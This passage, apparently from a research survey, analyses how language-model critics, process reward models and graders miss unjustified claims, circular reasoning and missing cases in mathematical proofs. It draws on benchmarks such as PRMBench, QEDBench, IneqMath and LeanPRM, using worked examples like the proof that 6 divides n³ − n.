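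A critic can get similar scores on two kinds of error but miss far more of one than the other. GPT-4o missed 34% of the flawed steps in solutions with circular logic and 65% in those with missing prerequisites, yet its scores for the two categories were almost the same. False alarms lowered its score for circular logic, where it rejected 35% of the sound steps, compared with 11% for missing prerequisites.

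Missing prerequisites are conditions, assumptions or premises that the argument needs but never states. Three of the four commercial models had their highest miss rate in this category. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, missed 73% of circular steps and 54% of steps with a missing prerequisite.

The Qwen PRM does worst on redundant steps, but a redundant step can be true, and someone who only wants to know whether a proof is valid has no reason to reject it. Song and colleagues also treat circular logic as a form of redundancy. They define it as reasoning that loops back to an earlier step, which a solver can do without assuming its conclusion.

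An error's position in the solution may also explain some of the differences. On average, the first confident false statement comes at step 11.4, and circular logic begins at step 4.9. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs detect errors better later in a solution, while commercial models perform about equally well throughout. Some PRMs may therefore miss circular logic partly because it appears early.

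The human baseline of 83.8 is rough because each human score in the table comes from one person. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent judged three categories each, with 50 problems per category. Even so, the best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored only 68.8.

### Later results on the same categories

Researchers have since made small improvements to trained PRMs. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), further training on paired solutions raised the overall score of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM from 65.5 to 67.3. Its score rose from 55.0 to 63.2 on circular logic and from 57.7 to 61.9 on missing prerequisites, but fell from 78.5 to 75.0 on confident false statements. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, further training on planning problems raised the same PRM's overall score to 67.5. One of the PRMs in *Error Typing for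 Smarter Rewards* (2025) also scored 67.3 overall, with 60.3 on missing prerequisites.

Some PRMBench scores may be too high because the benchmark reuses solutions from PRM800K, a common source of training data. For this reason, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* leaves out PRMs trained on PRM800K.

Missing prerequisites are also hard to spot outside mathematics. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the categories to 14 types of error in medical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the planted errors. The team's PRM, trained on similar examples, scored 86.6 overall, compared with 75.4 for the best prompted model, GPT-5.4. The PRM still missed nearly half of the prerequisite errors and about a third of the missing safety checks, even though including such errors in the training data had raised the detection rate by 7 points for prerequisites and 20 points for safety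 checks.

### Socratic-PRMBench

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by what the solver was doing when they occurred. It covers 20 types of error across six patterns of reasoning: restating the problem (transformation), splitting it into parts (decomposition), collecting relevant facts (regather), drawing a conclusion (deduction), checking earlier work (verification) and combining results (integration). GPT-4o inserted the errors, and 2,995 flawed solutions remained after filtering.

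The best critic, o3-mini, had a PRMScore of 75.7, followed by QwQ-32B with 73.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 73.5. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 68.0. Li and colleagues give miss rates only for the whole test, where o3-mini accepted 31% of wrong steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and the Qwen PRM 57%. For each type of error, they report PRMScores, which combine misses with false alarms.

Within a single pattern, scores can vary widely by type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.9 when the solver combined sound results into a wrong conclusion, 73.2 when the solver left out a crucial result, and 56.9 when the solver included an unnecessary one.

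Most critics did worse on the first three patterns than on the other three. Li and colleagues suggest that PRM training data contains too few examples of the first three. But errors in restating the problem begin at step 1.5 on average and affect 4.2 steps, while errors in combining results begin at step 7.2 and affect 2.0 steps. One overlooked early error can therefore count as several misses, which would lower a critic's score even if both kinds of error were equally hard to spot.

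### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Song and colleagues tried to make their planted errors realistic. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the flawed solutions to be plausible and to contain the intended type of error. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do a similar check on every solution, and 92.7% passed. In a sample, its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 93.3% of the time. However, this check could have removed errors that Gemini failed to recognise, and Gemini was also one of the critics tested.

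Some planted errors still look artificial. In one PRMBench problem, the solver needs the product of two squared sines, and GPT-4o inserted an irrelevant detour through the formula for a sum of sines. The formula and the first two lines that apply it are true, but the labels mark them all as wrong, so a critic that accepts them is scored as missing several errors. The first false calculation comes only at step 12. The solution ends with "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x," which a solver unaware of its error would be unlikely to write.

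PRMBench's mix of errors is also artificial. Eight of its categories have about 750 problems each, so circular logic makes up 12% of the test. In AdvancedMathBench, circular reasoning caused only 4% of GPT-5.5's failures at writing proofs and 6% of Intern-S2's. An overall PRMBench score is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors a critic would miss in real proofs.

Planted errors are more useful for comparing critics on a single type of error. The high miss rates for missing prerequisites are probably real, since they recur across models and in medicine. Kong and colleagues' proofs could provide the missing figures for natural errors if someone classified the errors that critics caught in the same way as those they missed.

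The categories in the three mathematical benchmarks overlap only roughly. These are the closest matches:

| Error | AdvancedMathBench | PRMBench | Socratic-PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified claim | Unjustified logical leap, unjustified assumption, misapplied theorem | Missing prerequisites (in part) | Invalid conclusion, unsound premise |
| Circular argument | Circular reasoning | Circular logic (defined as looping back) | None |
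| Missing case or condition | Incomplete argument, some misread problems | Missing prerequisites | Incomplete decomposition, regathering, premise or integration |
| Calculation that looks right | Computational error, false mathematical fact | False statements, subtly altered statements | Conclusion that contradicts known facts |
| Bad reasoning with a correct answer | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |
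| Confidently worded error | No separate category | Confident false statements | No separate category |

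## Why do unjustified claims pass?

Many unjustified claims are true, so a critic that only checks whether each statement is true finds nothing wrong with them. Here is the proof about n³ − n with its middle removed:

1. Factor the expression: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. This product is clearly divisible by 6.
3. Hence 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. ∎

Every line is true, so a critic that tests step 2 with numbers finds no error. For n = 1 to 5 it gets 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6. If the solver had written 12 instead of 6, the same test would have exposed the error at n = 2. To catch the gap, the critic has to check whether step 2 follows from what the solver has shown, and step 1 doesn't establish divisibility by 2 or 3.

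In a written proof, a step follows from the one before it if the intended reader could get from one to the other by routine work. Logical entailment is too weak a test, because a theorem follows from any premises, since the axioms alone are enough to prove it. The critic therefore has to judge what the reader can work out as well as the mathematics.

### Gap-filling

In gap-filling, a critic supplies a premise or argument that the solver left out, then credits the solver with it. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from a set of 900 logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists rules and facts in plain English, and the solver has to derive a stated goal from them step by step.

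In this puzzle, Rule 5 has the form "if Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled", where each word stands for a longer statement. One solver, QwQ-32B, had derived Operational and was given Dispensers as a fact. It concluded Controlled from these two statements without citing Rule 5. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, rejected the step because the cited statements don't imply Controlled without the rule. The language-model judges accepted it. Another solver cited Rule 5 for the same conclusion, and every judge accepted that step.

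Wu and colleagues think the judges put plausibility ahead of strict logic and may have reconstructed the rule from the context or their own background knowledge. If a judge took Rule 5 from the puzzle, its leniency was fairly harmless, because the solver could repair the step by citing the rule. But a judge that relied on plausibility might accept the step even if the puzzle had no Rule 5. Deleting the rule and asking the judges again would show which explanation is right.

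The paper gives no separate rate for gap-filling, but it does report how often each judge agreed with human annotators:

| Judge | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with extended reasoning | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating for Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The disagreements include valid steps that the judges rejected, so they aren't all misses. The first and last rows are still informative because both use DeepSeek. Agreement on steps was more than 21 points higher when DeepSeek only translated the sentences into formal logic and Prover9 decided what followed, even though DeepSeek had reference solutions only when it judged alone. DeepSeek apparently understood the sentences well enough and made most of its errors in deciding what they implied. However, the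 annotators were four of the paper's authors, who may have shared the prover's strict standard.

Gonzalez and colleagues noticed a similar leniency in QEDBench. Their experts traced the chain of implications from hypothesis to conclusion, while the model graders tended to give some credit for any coherent mathematics, even if it was irrelevant to the problem.

Mathematical proofs are harder to judge than these puzzles, which list everything the solver may use. A proof relies on unstated background knowledge, so a critic has to fill some gaps.

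### Checkers that look for missing steps

A critic can miss gaps even when it is told to look for them. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the style of complete, correct solutions, so they first used GPT-OSS-120B to filter out the rest. The model checked the final answer, then whether each step followed from the problem statement, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact.

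This filter and GPT-5.4, a stronger model, gave different verdicts on 17 of 200 randomly chosen solutions. The team checked those 17 by hand and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 13. In 10 of the 13, the completeness checker had accepted a solution that omitted an important step. It was too strict in two others, and the last involved a confusingly reworded problem.

Most of the 10 solutions used a technique that could plausibly have worked if the solver had finished the argument. That would fit gap-filling, since a checker that can see how the argument is meant to conclude may overlook that the solver never completed it.

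The count of ten misses in 200 solutions is probably too low. Nobody examined the 183 cases where the two verdicts agreed, and both models may have accepted the same gaps in some of them. The completeness checker did worse without the answer check, disagreeing with GPT-5.4 on 24 solutions. Adding the answer check could only turn acceptances into rejections, so the completeness checker must have accepted at least seven solutions that both GPT-5.4 and the answer check rejected. These counts don't give a miss rate without the number of incomplete solutions in the sample.

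The checker's instructions may also be too permissive for some problems. If they allow standard facts, the checker could accept the shortened proof above, because it is a standard fact that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive integers.

### Separate judges for separate flaws

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate judge for each kind of flaw. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level problems in which the solver finds the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. One judge checks the final answer, and four check the reasoning. The last column shows how often solutions failed each judge, averaged over 29 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

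| Judge | What it rejects | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | Important conclusions without support | 85.0% |
| Toy case | General conclusions drawn from particular values | 59.7% |
| Numerical approximation | Rounded values used in the derivation | 26.9% |
| Numerical computation | Arithmetic errors | 6.8% |

On average, the models gave the right final answer 43.0% of the time, but only 5.0% of solutions also passed all four reasoning judges. About 88% of the correct answers came with reasoning that failed at least one judge. The share was 92% for Grok 3 mini, which had the most correct answers, and 43% for o3, which had the most solutions that passed every judge. The rates in the table also cover solutions with wrong answers, so they don't show how many solutions with correct answers failed because of a logical gap.

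In one toy-case error, the solver evaluates (a/(b + c))² + b/(c + a) + (c/(a + b))² at two points. It gets 1 when a = b = c and 2 when a = 0 and b = c = 1, then concludes that the expression is always at least 1. This is true for positive numbers, but two examples can't prove it.

Checked examples can be one statement short of a proof. Suppose a solver checks that 6 divides n³ − n for n = 0 to 5 and stops there. This is a toy-case argument, but it would be a complete proof if the solver added that the remainder of n³ − n when divided by 6 depends only on the remainder of n.

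The instructions for the logical gap judge allow a solver to use simple algebra and well-known results, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, without deriving them. But naming a method isn't enough. A solver who writes that a numerical check confirms the minimum must show the numbers, and one who appeals to an optimization method must show the key steps.

With these instructions, the judge's verdicts matched human labels on 96% of solutions in a development set. The verdicts of a single judge that looked for all the flaws at once matched them poorly. The development problems were easier than the test problems, so the specialized judges may have been less accurate on the benchmark, and some of the 85% may be false alarms.

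### False lemmas and misquoted theorems

A critic can also accept a false claim because it lacks the knowledge to reject it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) studied this problem in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* by auditing eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the ten questions in First Proof, a set drawn from mathematicians' own research. Every proof relied on at least one unsupported claim presented as background knowledge, an error they call premise smuggling.

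One question is, roughly, whether the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability measure from quantum field theory, and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. One of the proofs reached the opposite answer by starting from the claim that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, Gaussian one, described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the argument follows from it, so a critic without specialist knowledge who trusted the claim would have little reason to reject the proof.

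Checking citations would not have exposed these errors. An automatic search matched 16 of the 22 citations in the eight proofs to real papers, and the audit found no confirmed fabrication among the other six. But First Proof, which tested stronger models, reports that some of their proofs cited lemmas that don't exist.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector for smuggled premises. It searches for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "clearly", then has a small language model check whether the sentence makes a non-trivial, unsupported claim that the proof depends on. All five claims it confirmed were real problems, but they came from only four of the eight proofs, and the other four contained no such phrases. One of those four applied a real integral formula to an integral with an extra factor, which the theorem behind the formula doesn't cover.

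Eight proofs are too few to estimate how common each error is, and the same researchers built the detector and decided which claims were unjustified. Still, the four missed proofs show that searching for suspicious wording can't catch every unsupported claim. A critic also has to compare each theorem's conditions with how the solver uses it.

A misquoted theorem can lead to a true conclusion. Suppose step 4 of the original proof about n³ − n read, "When two integers each divide a number, their product divides it as well." This is false without the word "coprime", as in the earlier example of 4 and 6, but the conclusion about 2 and 3 is still true. A critic that knows the correct theorem may supply the missing word without noticing, which is another case of gap-filling. If the theorem is obscure, the critic may not know that a condition is missing.

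The instructions in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) let a checker accept the conclusion of an established result but require it to verify that the solver applied the result correctly. This should help catch real theorems used outside their conditions. It should help less with invented theorems, because the checker must first determine whether the result is established.

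### Can a formal checker find the gaps?

Lean won't accept a claim because it sounds plausible, which makes it an appealing way to find unjustified steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to label the LeanPRM proofs in three stages:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in one pass and pairs each sentence with Lean code meant to carry it out. It never sees Lean's response, because it might then repair the natural errors that the researchers want to collect.
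2. Lean runs the code and identifies the first step that fails.
3. A second model reads the proof and Lean's error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the code is at fault. It gets one attempt to repair faulty code. It also discards proofs in which the sentences and the code disagree.

This produced 10,634 labelled proofs, of which 4,264 are flawed. The researchers sorted the first error in each flawed proof into one of ten classes, six for mathematical errors and four for problems with the code. The most common class was unjustified assumptions, claims that the preceding steps don't support, which made up 21.3% of flawed proofs before the final filtering. In one example, the solver asserts without giving a reason that conjugating x by y leaves x unchanged, which is equivalent to xy = yx.

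Claude Opus 5, reviewing the labels blind, judged 13 of 30 steps sound in this class and in one other. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. In each of the four classes of code problem, the model judged 23 to 28 of 30 steps sound, so the researchers removed those classes from the dataset.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' explanation for most of the 13 steps is that the mathematics was sound, but the Lean code failed for formal reasons and the second model misclassified the failure as a mathematical error. If so, these steps are weak evidence about where a routine omission ends and a gap begins. They do show that capable models can reach different verdicts on whether a step is justified, since the second model had faulted all 30.

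Lean can also miss a gap in a written proof when the code supplies the missing argument. Suppose a solver wrote "this product is clearly divisible by 6" and paired it with code that works through every possible remainder. Lean would accept the code, and the sentence could then get a "correct" label even though the written proof contains no argument. The pair would also pass the second model's check that the sentence and the code state the same mathematics, because both state that 6 divides the product.

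The ProcessBench results of critics trained on these labels are more direct evidence of a blurred line. LeanPRM counts the first unjustified step as an error, which is stricter than ProcessBench's rule. Over successive stages of training, the number of times one critic flagged a step before the human-labelled error rose from 158 to 379. The researchers suspect it was learning the stricter standard. However, they also changed the training data between the first two measurements, and they haven't audited the early flags, some of which could be plain mistakes.

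### Which gaps may a proof leave?

Experts leave gaps in their proofs too, and a proof that justified every line would be tedious to read. So a critic that accepts an unjustified claim hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Deciding which gaps are acceptable is difficult, and researchers have given their checkers quite different rules.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a checker flags a missing justification if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not justify it by standard methods. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* similarly distinguishes a genuine gap, which needs a substantive new argument, from an "acceptable elision", a correct step that is obvious to an expert or needs no explicit justification. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) uses a much stricter standard for proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.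 A proof gets 7 points if it is complete and 0 if it leaves any step it depends on unproved.

The shortened proof about n³ − n would probably pass under the first two rules, because a competent reader can show in a few lines that 6 divides the product, but it would get 0 under the third.

The stricter verdict seems right for an exam or a homework problem. Step 2 asserts almost exactly what the solver was supposed to prove, so accepting it would mean accepting the theorem without a proof. The same sentence would be fine in a research paper that needed the fact in passing. A good rule must therefore depend on both what the problem asks for and how hard the gap is to fill.

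How much detail an argument needs also depends on the reader. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may prefer a compressed argument and supply the missing steps, while a novice may need them written out. Extra detail also helps someone trying to confirm a new result, since each step has to be checkable.

Different standards can explain some apparent misses, but not all of them. Petrov and colleagues' checker wrongly accepted 10 solutions, all of which lacked steps that the team considered important even for a reader who could use standard facts freely. The claim about the Φ⁴₃ measure is false, so adding detail cannot repair it.

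A critic may have to fill a gap to find out whether it is routine. It errs when it does this silently and gives the solver credit for the result. If the critic wrote out the missing argument, a person could see how much the solver had left out. For "clearly divisible by 6", the critic would have to write most of the original proof.

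## Can critics detect circular reasoning?

Critics catch some circular arguments and accept others, but few studies measure how often. An argument is circular, or begs the question, when it uses its conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, also count hidden premises that the solver relies on without stating. Here is a circular proof about n³ − n:

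1. For every integer n, n³ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 6.
2. Hence 6 divides n³ − n. ∎

Both statements are true, and the second follows from the first. But step 1 restates the theorem, because two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 6 exactly when 6 divides their difference.

The same two lines could appear in a valid proof. The remainder of n³ when divided by 6 depends only on the remainder of n, and the cubes of 0 to 5 are 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, which leave remainders 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A solver who adds this to step 1 has proved the theorem. A critic has to check what supports step 1 to tell the two versions apart.

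### Why every step can look fine

"P, therefore P" is a valid inference, since any statement follows from itself. A critic that only asks whether each step follows from the statements it relies on will therefore accept a circular argument of any length. This one takes three steps:

1. n³ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 2, and also when divided by 3, because n³ − n is a multiple of 6.
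2. Since 2 and 3 are coprime, n³ and n also leave the same remainder when divided by 6.
3. Hence 6 divides n³ − n. ∎

The fault shows up in a graph of the claims, with an arrow from each claim to the one it rests on:

| Label | Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 divides n³ − n | C |
| B | n³ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 2 and by 3 | A |
| C | n³ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 6 | B |

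The arrows from the theorem, A, form a loop because A rests on C, C rests on B, and B rests on A. The coprimality of 2 and 3 is a known fact, but it only helps derive C from B. In the correct proof, every path from the theorem ends at something the solver may take for granted, such as the fact that one of two consecutive integers is even.

A program can quickly check a graph of which steps depend on which for loops, but building the graph is harder. The critic has to identify what each step relies on and match claims that are the same but worded differently. If it treated "n³ − n is a multiple of 6" and "6 divides n³ − n" as separate claims, the graph would show a chain with an unsupported start instead of a loop.

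Proof-checkers can also use a simpler rule: a step may rely only on the problem's conditions, earlier steps and established results. Every loop within a proof breaks this rule, because the first claim in the loop relies on a later one. In the example, step 1 breaks the rule, so a critic that reads one step at a time can still catch this loop if it keeps track of what the solver has proved so far. The rule doesn't help when the loop includes an established result from outside the proof.

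Some loops of implications are harmless. To show that three statements are equivalent, mathematicians often prove that A implies B, B implies C and C implies A. This shows that the three statements are either all true or all false, without assuming that A is true. A critic that rejected every loop of implications would reject these valid proofs.

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude from QEDBench that graders can't yet track dependencies across a whole proof. They cite DAG-Math, an earlier project that mapped reasoning onto graphs without loops and found that models reach correct answers more often than they produce valid derivations. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* bans loops in the proofs it checks.

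### Common disguises

Solvers rarely write "P, therefore P" outright. Sometimes they assume the conclusion in different words, as in the proof about remainders. This is easy to do in geometry, where many facts have several equivalent forms. Suppose a solver has to show that the points A, B, C and D lie on a circle, with C and D on the same side of the line AB. It writes that the angles ACB and ADB are equal because they stand on the same arc, and concludes that the four points lie on a circle. Equal angles would prove this, but the solver has already assumed that the points lie on a circle by saying that the angles stand on the same arc.

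Circular reasoning is also hard to spot when a proof uses a lemma whose usual proof needs the theorem being proved. For example, students often find the limit of sin x / x as x approaches 0 by L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom by their derivatives. This gives cos x / 1, which approaches 1. The answer is right, but the method needs the derivative of sine. By definition, the derivative of sine at 0 is the limit of (sin h − sin 0)/h, or sin h / h, as h approaches 0, which is the same limit the students were trying to find.

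A critic can't detect this loop from the written steps alone, since L'Hôpital's rule and the derivative of sine are both established results. It has to know which results came first, because whether the argument is circular depends on how the course defines sine. If the course defines sine by a power series, the derivative follows from the series and the argument is sound, though roundabout.

An induction can also assume the case it must prove. A correct induction for n³ − n assumes that 6 divides k³ − k for some particular k, then uses the identity

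(k + 1)³ − (k + 1) = (k³ − k) + 3k(k + 1).

The first term on the right is divisible by 6 by assumption. The second is too, because one of k and k + 1 is even. In the circular version, the solver assumes that 6 divides n³ − n "for every n", then applies this to n = k + 1. The two versions can look almost identical, and the circular one may include the identity without needing it.

### How QEDBench's graders handled circular proofs

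Gonzalez and colleagues discuss two problems where experts objected that solvers had assumed what they were supposed to prove. In the first, pₙ is the nth prime, and the solver has to show that the ratio pₙ / (n log n) can't remain a fixed amount above 1, or a fixed amount below 1, from some point on. This follows immediately from the prime number theorem, which says that the ratio approaches 1. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the theorem openly, which the expert said "makes the question pointless". The research version of o3 tried to avoid the theorem but used it in passing.

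The second problem is to prove that the number of permutations that alternately rise and fall equals an alternating sum. The sum counts all permutations with an even number of descents (places where an entry is larger than the next) and subtracts those with an odd number. According to the expert, o3 wrote at length and eventually assumed the result, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asserted a slightly different form of it.

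The table shows the scores out of 1 for these five proofs. Some graders gave a proof two different scores, and the table lists both.

| Grader | Primes: GPT-5 Pro | Primes: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Primes: o3 | Permutations: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Permutations: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
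| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | – | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | – | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | – | – | 0.9 | – |

Gonzalez and colleagues print the graders' comments only for scores below 1, so a dash probably means full marks, though a missing score would look the same. If the dashes do mean full marks, all seven graders gave full marks to a proof that the expert scored 0.25. None of the listed scores is lower than the experts'.

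In the critics' comments, Claude Opus 4.5 called o3's use of the prime number theorem a "critical circular reasoning issue", and GPT-5.2 Pro objected to the same step. Grok 4 also gave this proof 0.5, but because o3 had confused two kinds of limit. GPT-5.2 Pro then gave 0.9 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof, which relies on the theorem even more heavily, and said that the theorem was used correctly.

GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency here is defensible. The prime number theorem has proofs that don't depend on the weaker result, so citing it isn't circular in the strict sense. The expert objected that o3 had assumed something stronger than the result, which the problem seemed to rule out. However, o3 needed the theorem only to show that log pₙ / log n approaches 1, which follows from much weaker bounds on the primes, and the expert thought the proof could be repaired.

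The permutation proofs are clearer failures, because the statement they claim to prove is false as written. For n = 2, one permutation has no descents and the other has one, so the alternating sum is 0, yet there is at least one alternating permutation. Grok 4 made this check in one of its comments on o3's proof. DeepSeek-V3 scored the same proof 0.75 and wrote that its "core idea and final result are correct".

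In a third case, even the expert's label is debatable. A solver needed to show that an isomorphism φ between two fields leaves every rational number q unchanged, and wrote φ(q) = qφ(1) = q. The expert took this to assume φ(q) = q in order to prove it. But the solver gave no reason for the first equality, and whether the step is circular depends on which reason the reader supplies. The equality follows from the fact that φ preserves sums. For instance, three copies of φ(1/3) add up to φ(1), so φ(1/3) = φ(1)/3. On this reading, the solver left a gap that a reader can fill. If the reader instead relies on φ preserving products, that gives only φ(q) = φ(q)φ(1), and replacing φ(q) on the right by q would assume the result.

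These proofs are examples that Gonzalez and colleagues chose to illustrate failures, so they can't give a miss rate.

### Does PRMBench test for circular reasoning?

PRMBench's circular logic category may mostly test something else, because Song and colleagues treat circularity as a kind of redundancy. Suppose a solver reaches step 4 of the correct proof about n³ − n, then adds two sentences:

- Since 6 divides the product, both 2 and 3 divide it.
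- Since 2 and 3 are coprime and both divide the product, 6 divides it.

These two sentences are circular and waste the reader's time, but the proof is still valid because deleting them leaves a complete argument. In a question-begging proof, deleting the circular part leaves the conclusion without support.

If GPT-4o inserted a loop, the result is merely repetitive if the original argument remains intact, but may beg the question if the loop replaced part of it. The category could contain both cases, so its miss rates are weak evidence of how well critics detect question-begging.

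### How common are circular proofs?

Circular reasoning seems to be one of the less common errors in model-written proofs. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators with olympiad or research backgrounds judged five models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. They sorted the errors into six types, including begging the question. Invented facts were the most common type for four of the models, and methods proposed without justification came second overall. Circular arguments were more common in geometry than in other fields, but the discussion gives no percentage for them. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

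The paper's main example shows how hard it is to count these errors. A polynomial P(x, y, z) keeps its value under three given substitutions, and the solver has to show that P depends only on t = x² + y² + z² − xyz. The solver correctly checks that t also keeps its value under the substitutions, then concludes that P depends only on t. The evaluators labelled this begging the question, but it could equally be an unjustified leap, because two quantities can keep their values under the same substitution without one determining the other. For example, swapping x and y changes neither x + y nor xy, but the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) have the same sum and different products.

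Classifications also differ between papers. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee list four failure modes, with no separate category for circular reasoning. The closest is premise smuggling, which is circular only when the smuggled premise depends on the conclusion or is equivalent to it.

Guo and colleagues include circular reasoning as an error category, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors in ten models' proofs of 200 problems. In one case, it found a circular argument in a proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro had itself written, so critics can detect some circular arguments. But human checkers tested only its pass-or-fail verdicts, so it is unclear how accurate its error labels are. Gonzalez and colleagues cite this work as finding that circular reasoning is a primary weakness of current models, but Guo and colleagues' own summary emphasises faulty single steps, invented premises and incomplete proofs.

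None of this gives a miss rate for circularity. Mahdavi and colleagues asked the five models to judge solutions, and the models accepted 31% to 50% of the flawed ones and only 26% to 52% of the correct ones, but the figures for flawed solutions pool all six types of error. In AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 missed three circular arguments and Intern-S2 missed six. There were therefore at least six to find, so GPT-5.5 missed at most half of them, but the counts are too small to conclude much more.

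Matched pairs of proofs would be a better test. In one version of the proof about remainders, the solver would justify step 1 by working out the six cubes. In the other, it would justify the same step by saying that n³ − n is a multiple of 6. A critic that can detect circular reasoning should accept the first version and reject the second.

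## Why do missing cases go unnoticed?

A proof can leave out something it needs even though every step in it is correct. A critic that only labels steps then has nothing to mark. Here is the proof about n³ − n without its third case:

1. Factor the expression: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. The integers n − 1 and n are consecutive, so one of them is even and 2 divides the product.
3. If n = 3k for some integer k, then 3 divides n and therefore the product. Since 2 and 3 are coprime, 6 divides the product.
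4. If n = 3k + 1, then n − 1 = 3k, so 3 divides the product. Again, 6 divides the product. ∎

Each step is true and follows from what comes before it. But the solver never deals with n = 3k + 2, which covers a third of all integers. The missing case would take one line, because n + 1 is then 3k + 3.

A PRM that reads only up to the step it is scoring also can't tell whether a case is missing or still to come. Suppose a proof needs three cases and has covered two by step 4. Step 4 deserves the same score whether the proof ends there or continues with the third case, and if it ends there, the PRM has no later step to score.

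Suppose the solver adds a fifth step: "Hence 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n." The critic then has a faulty step to mark, because the conclusion covers more integers than the two cases do. But the conclusion is true, so testing it with numbers turns up no counterexample. To reject the step, the critic has to find that a complete proof needs three cases and that this one has only two. Checking step 4 is much easier, because the solver has already written everything the check needs.

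Omissions are also awkward to label, because a first-error label is a step number and a missing case doesn't have one. Labellers have to assign the error to a step that was written, such as the conclusion, even if they think that step isn't where the error is.

### Forms of omission

Solvers can leave out several kinds of thing:

| Form | Task | What the solver does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
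| Missing case | Prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n | Covers n = 3k and n = 3k + 1 | n = 3k + 2 |
| Unchecked hypothesis | Solve x² = 2x | Divides both sides by x and gets x = 2 | Dividing requires x ≠ 0, and x = 0 is also a solution |
| Unchecked boundary value | Prove that n² + n is odd for every positive integer n | Shows that if it is odd for n, it is odd for n + 1 | The first value, n = 1, which gives 2 |
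| Unproved converse | Prove that n² is even exactly when n is even | Shows that n² is even when n is even | A proof that n is even when n² is even |
| Construction that works in part of its range | For every ε > 0, find a positive number smaller than ε | Offers ε² | Any ε of 1 or more, for which ε² isn't smaller |

Some of these omissions don't affect the result. The theorem about n³ − n is true, and so is the converse about even squares, so an extra paragraph would complete either proof. The omitted boundary value, however, hides the fact that the theorem is false. The induction step for "n² + n is odd" is valid, because n² + n grows by 2(n + 1) each time, but n² + n is always even.

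Testing the conclusion with small numbers immediately exposes the boundary error and the faulty construction, but it doesn't help with the missing case or the converse error.

### Two omissions in QEDBench

A condition that a proof never uses can be a warning sign, because either the theorem holds without it or the solver has overlooked the part of the argument where it matters. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a graph theory example in which solvers had to define the dual of a plane graph, a network drawn without crossings. The dual has one vertex inside each face (region) of the drawing and one edge across each original edge. Its faces match the original vertices only if the original graph is connected.

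For example, a graph made of two separate triangles has 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 faces, counting the outside. Its dual therefore has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so it has 5 faces by Euler's formula for connected plane graphs, vertices − edges + faces = 2. That is one too few to match the 6 original vertices.

None of the five solvers used connectedness, and the experts gave each proof 0.5 out of 1. A model grader gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof a passing score of 0.9 and called the construction "mathematically sound". (According to the grading log, the grader was Claude Opus 4.5, not Claude Sonnet 4.5 as stated in the paper's discussion.) The grader also praised the solver for stating that each edge borders exactly two faces. Taken literally, that statement also misses a case, because an edge whose removal would disconnect the graph has the same face on both sides.

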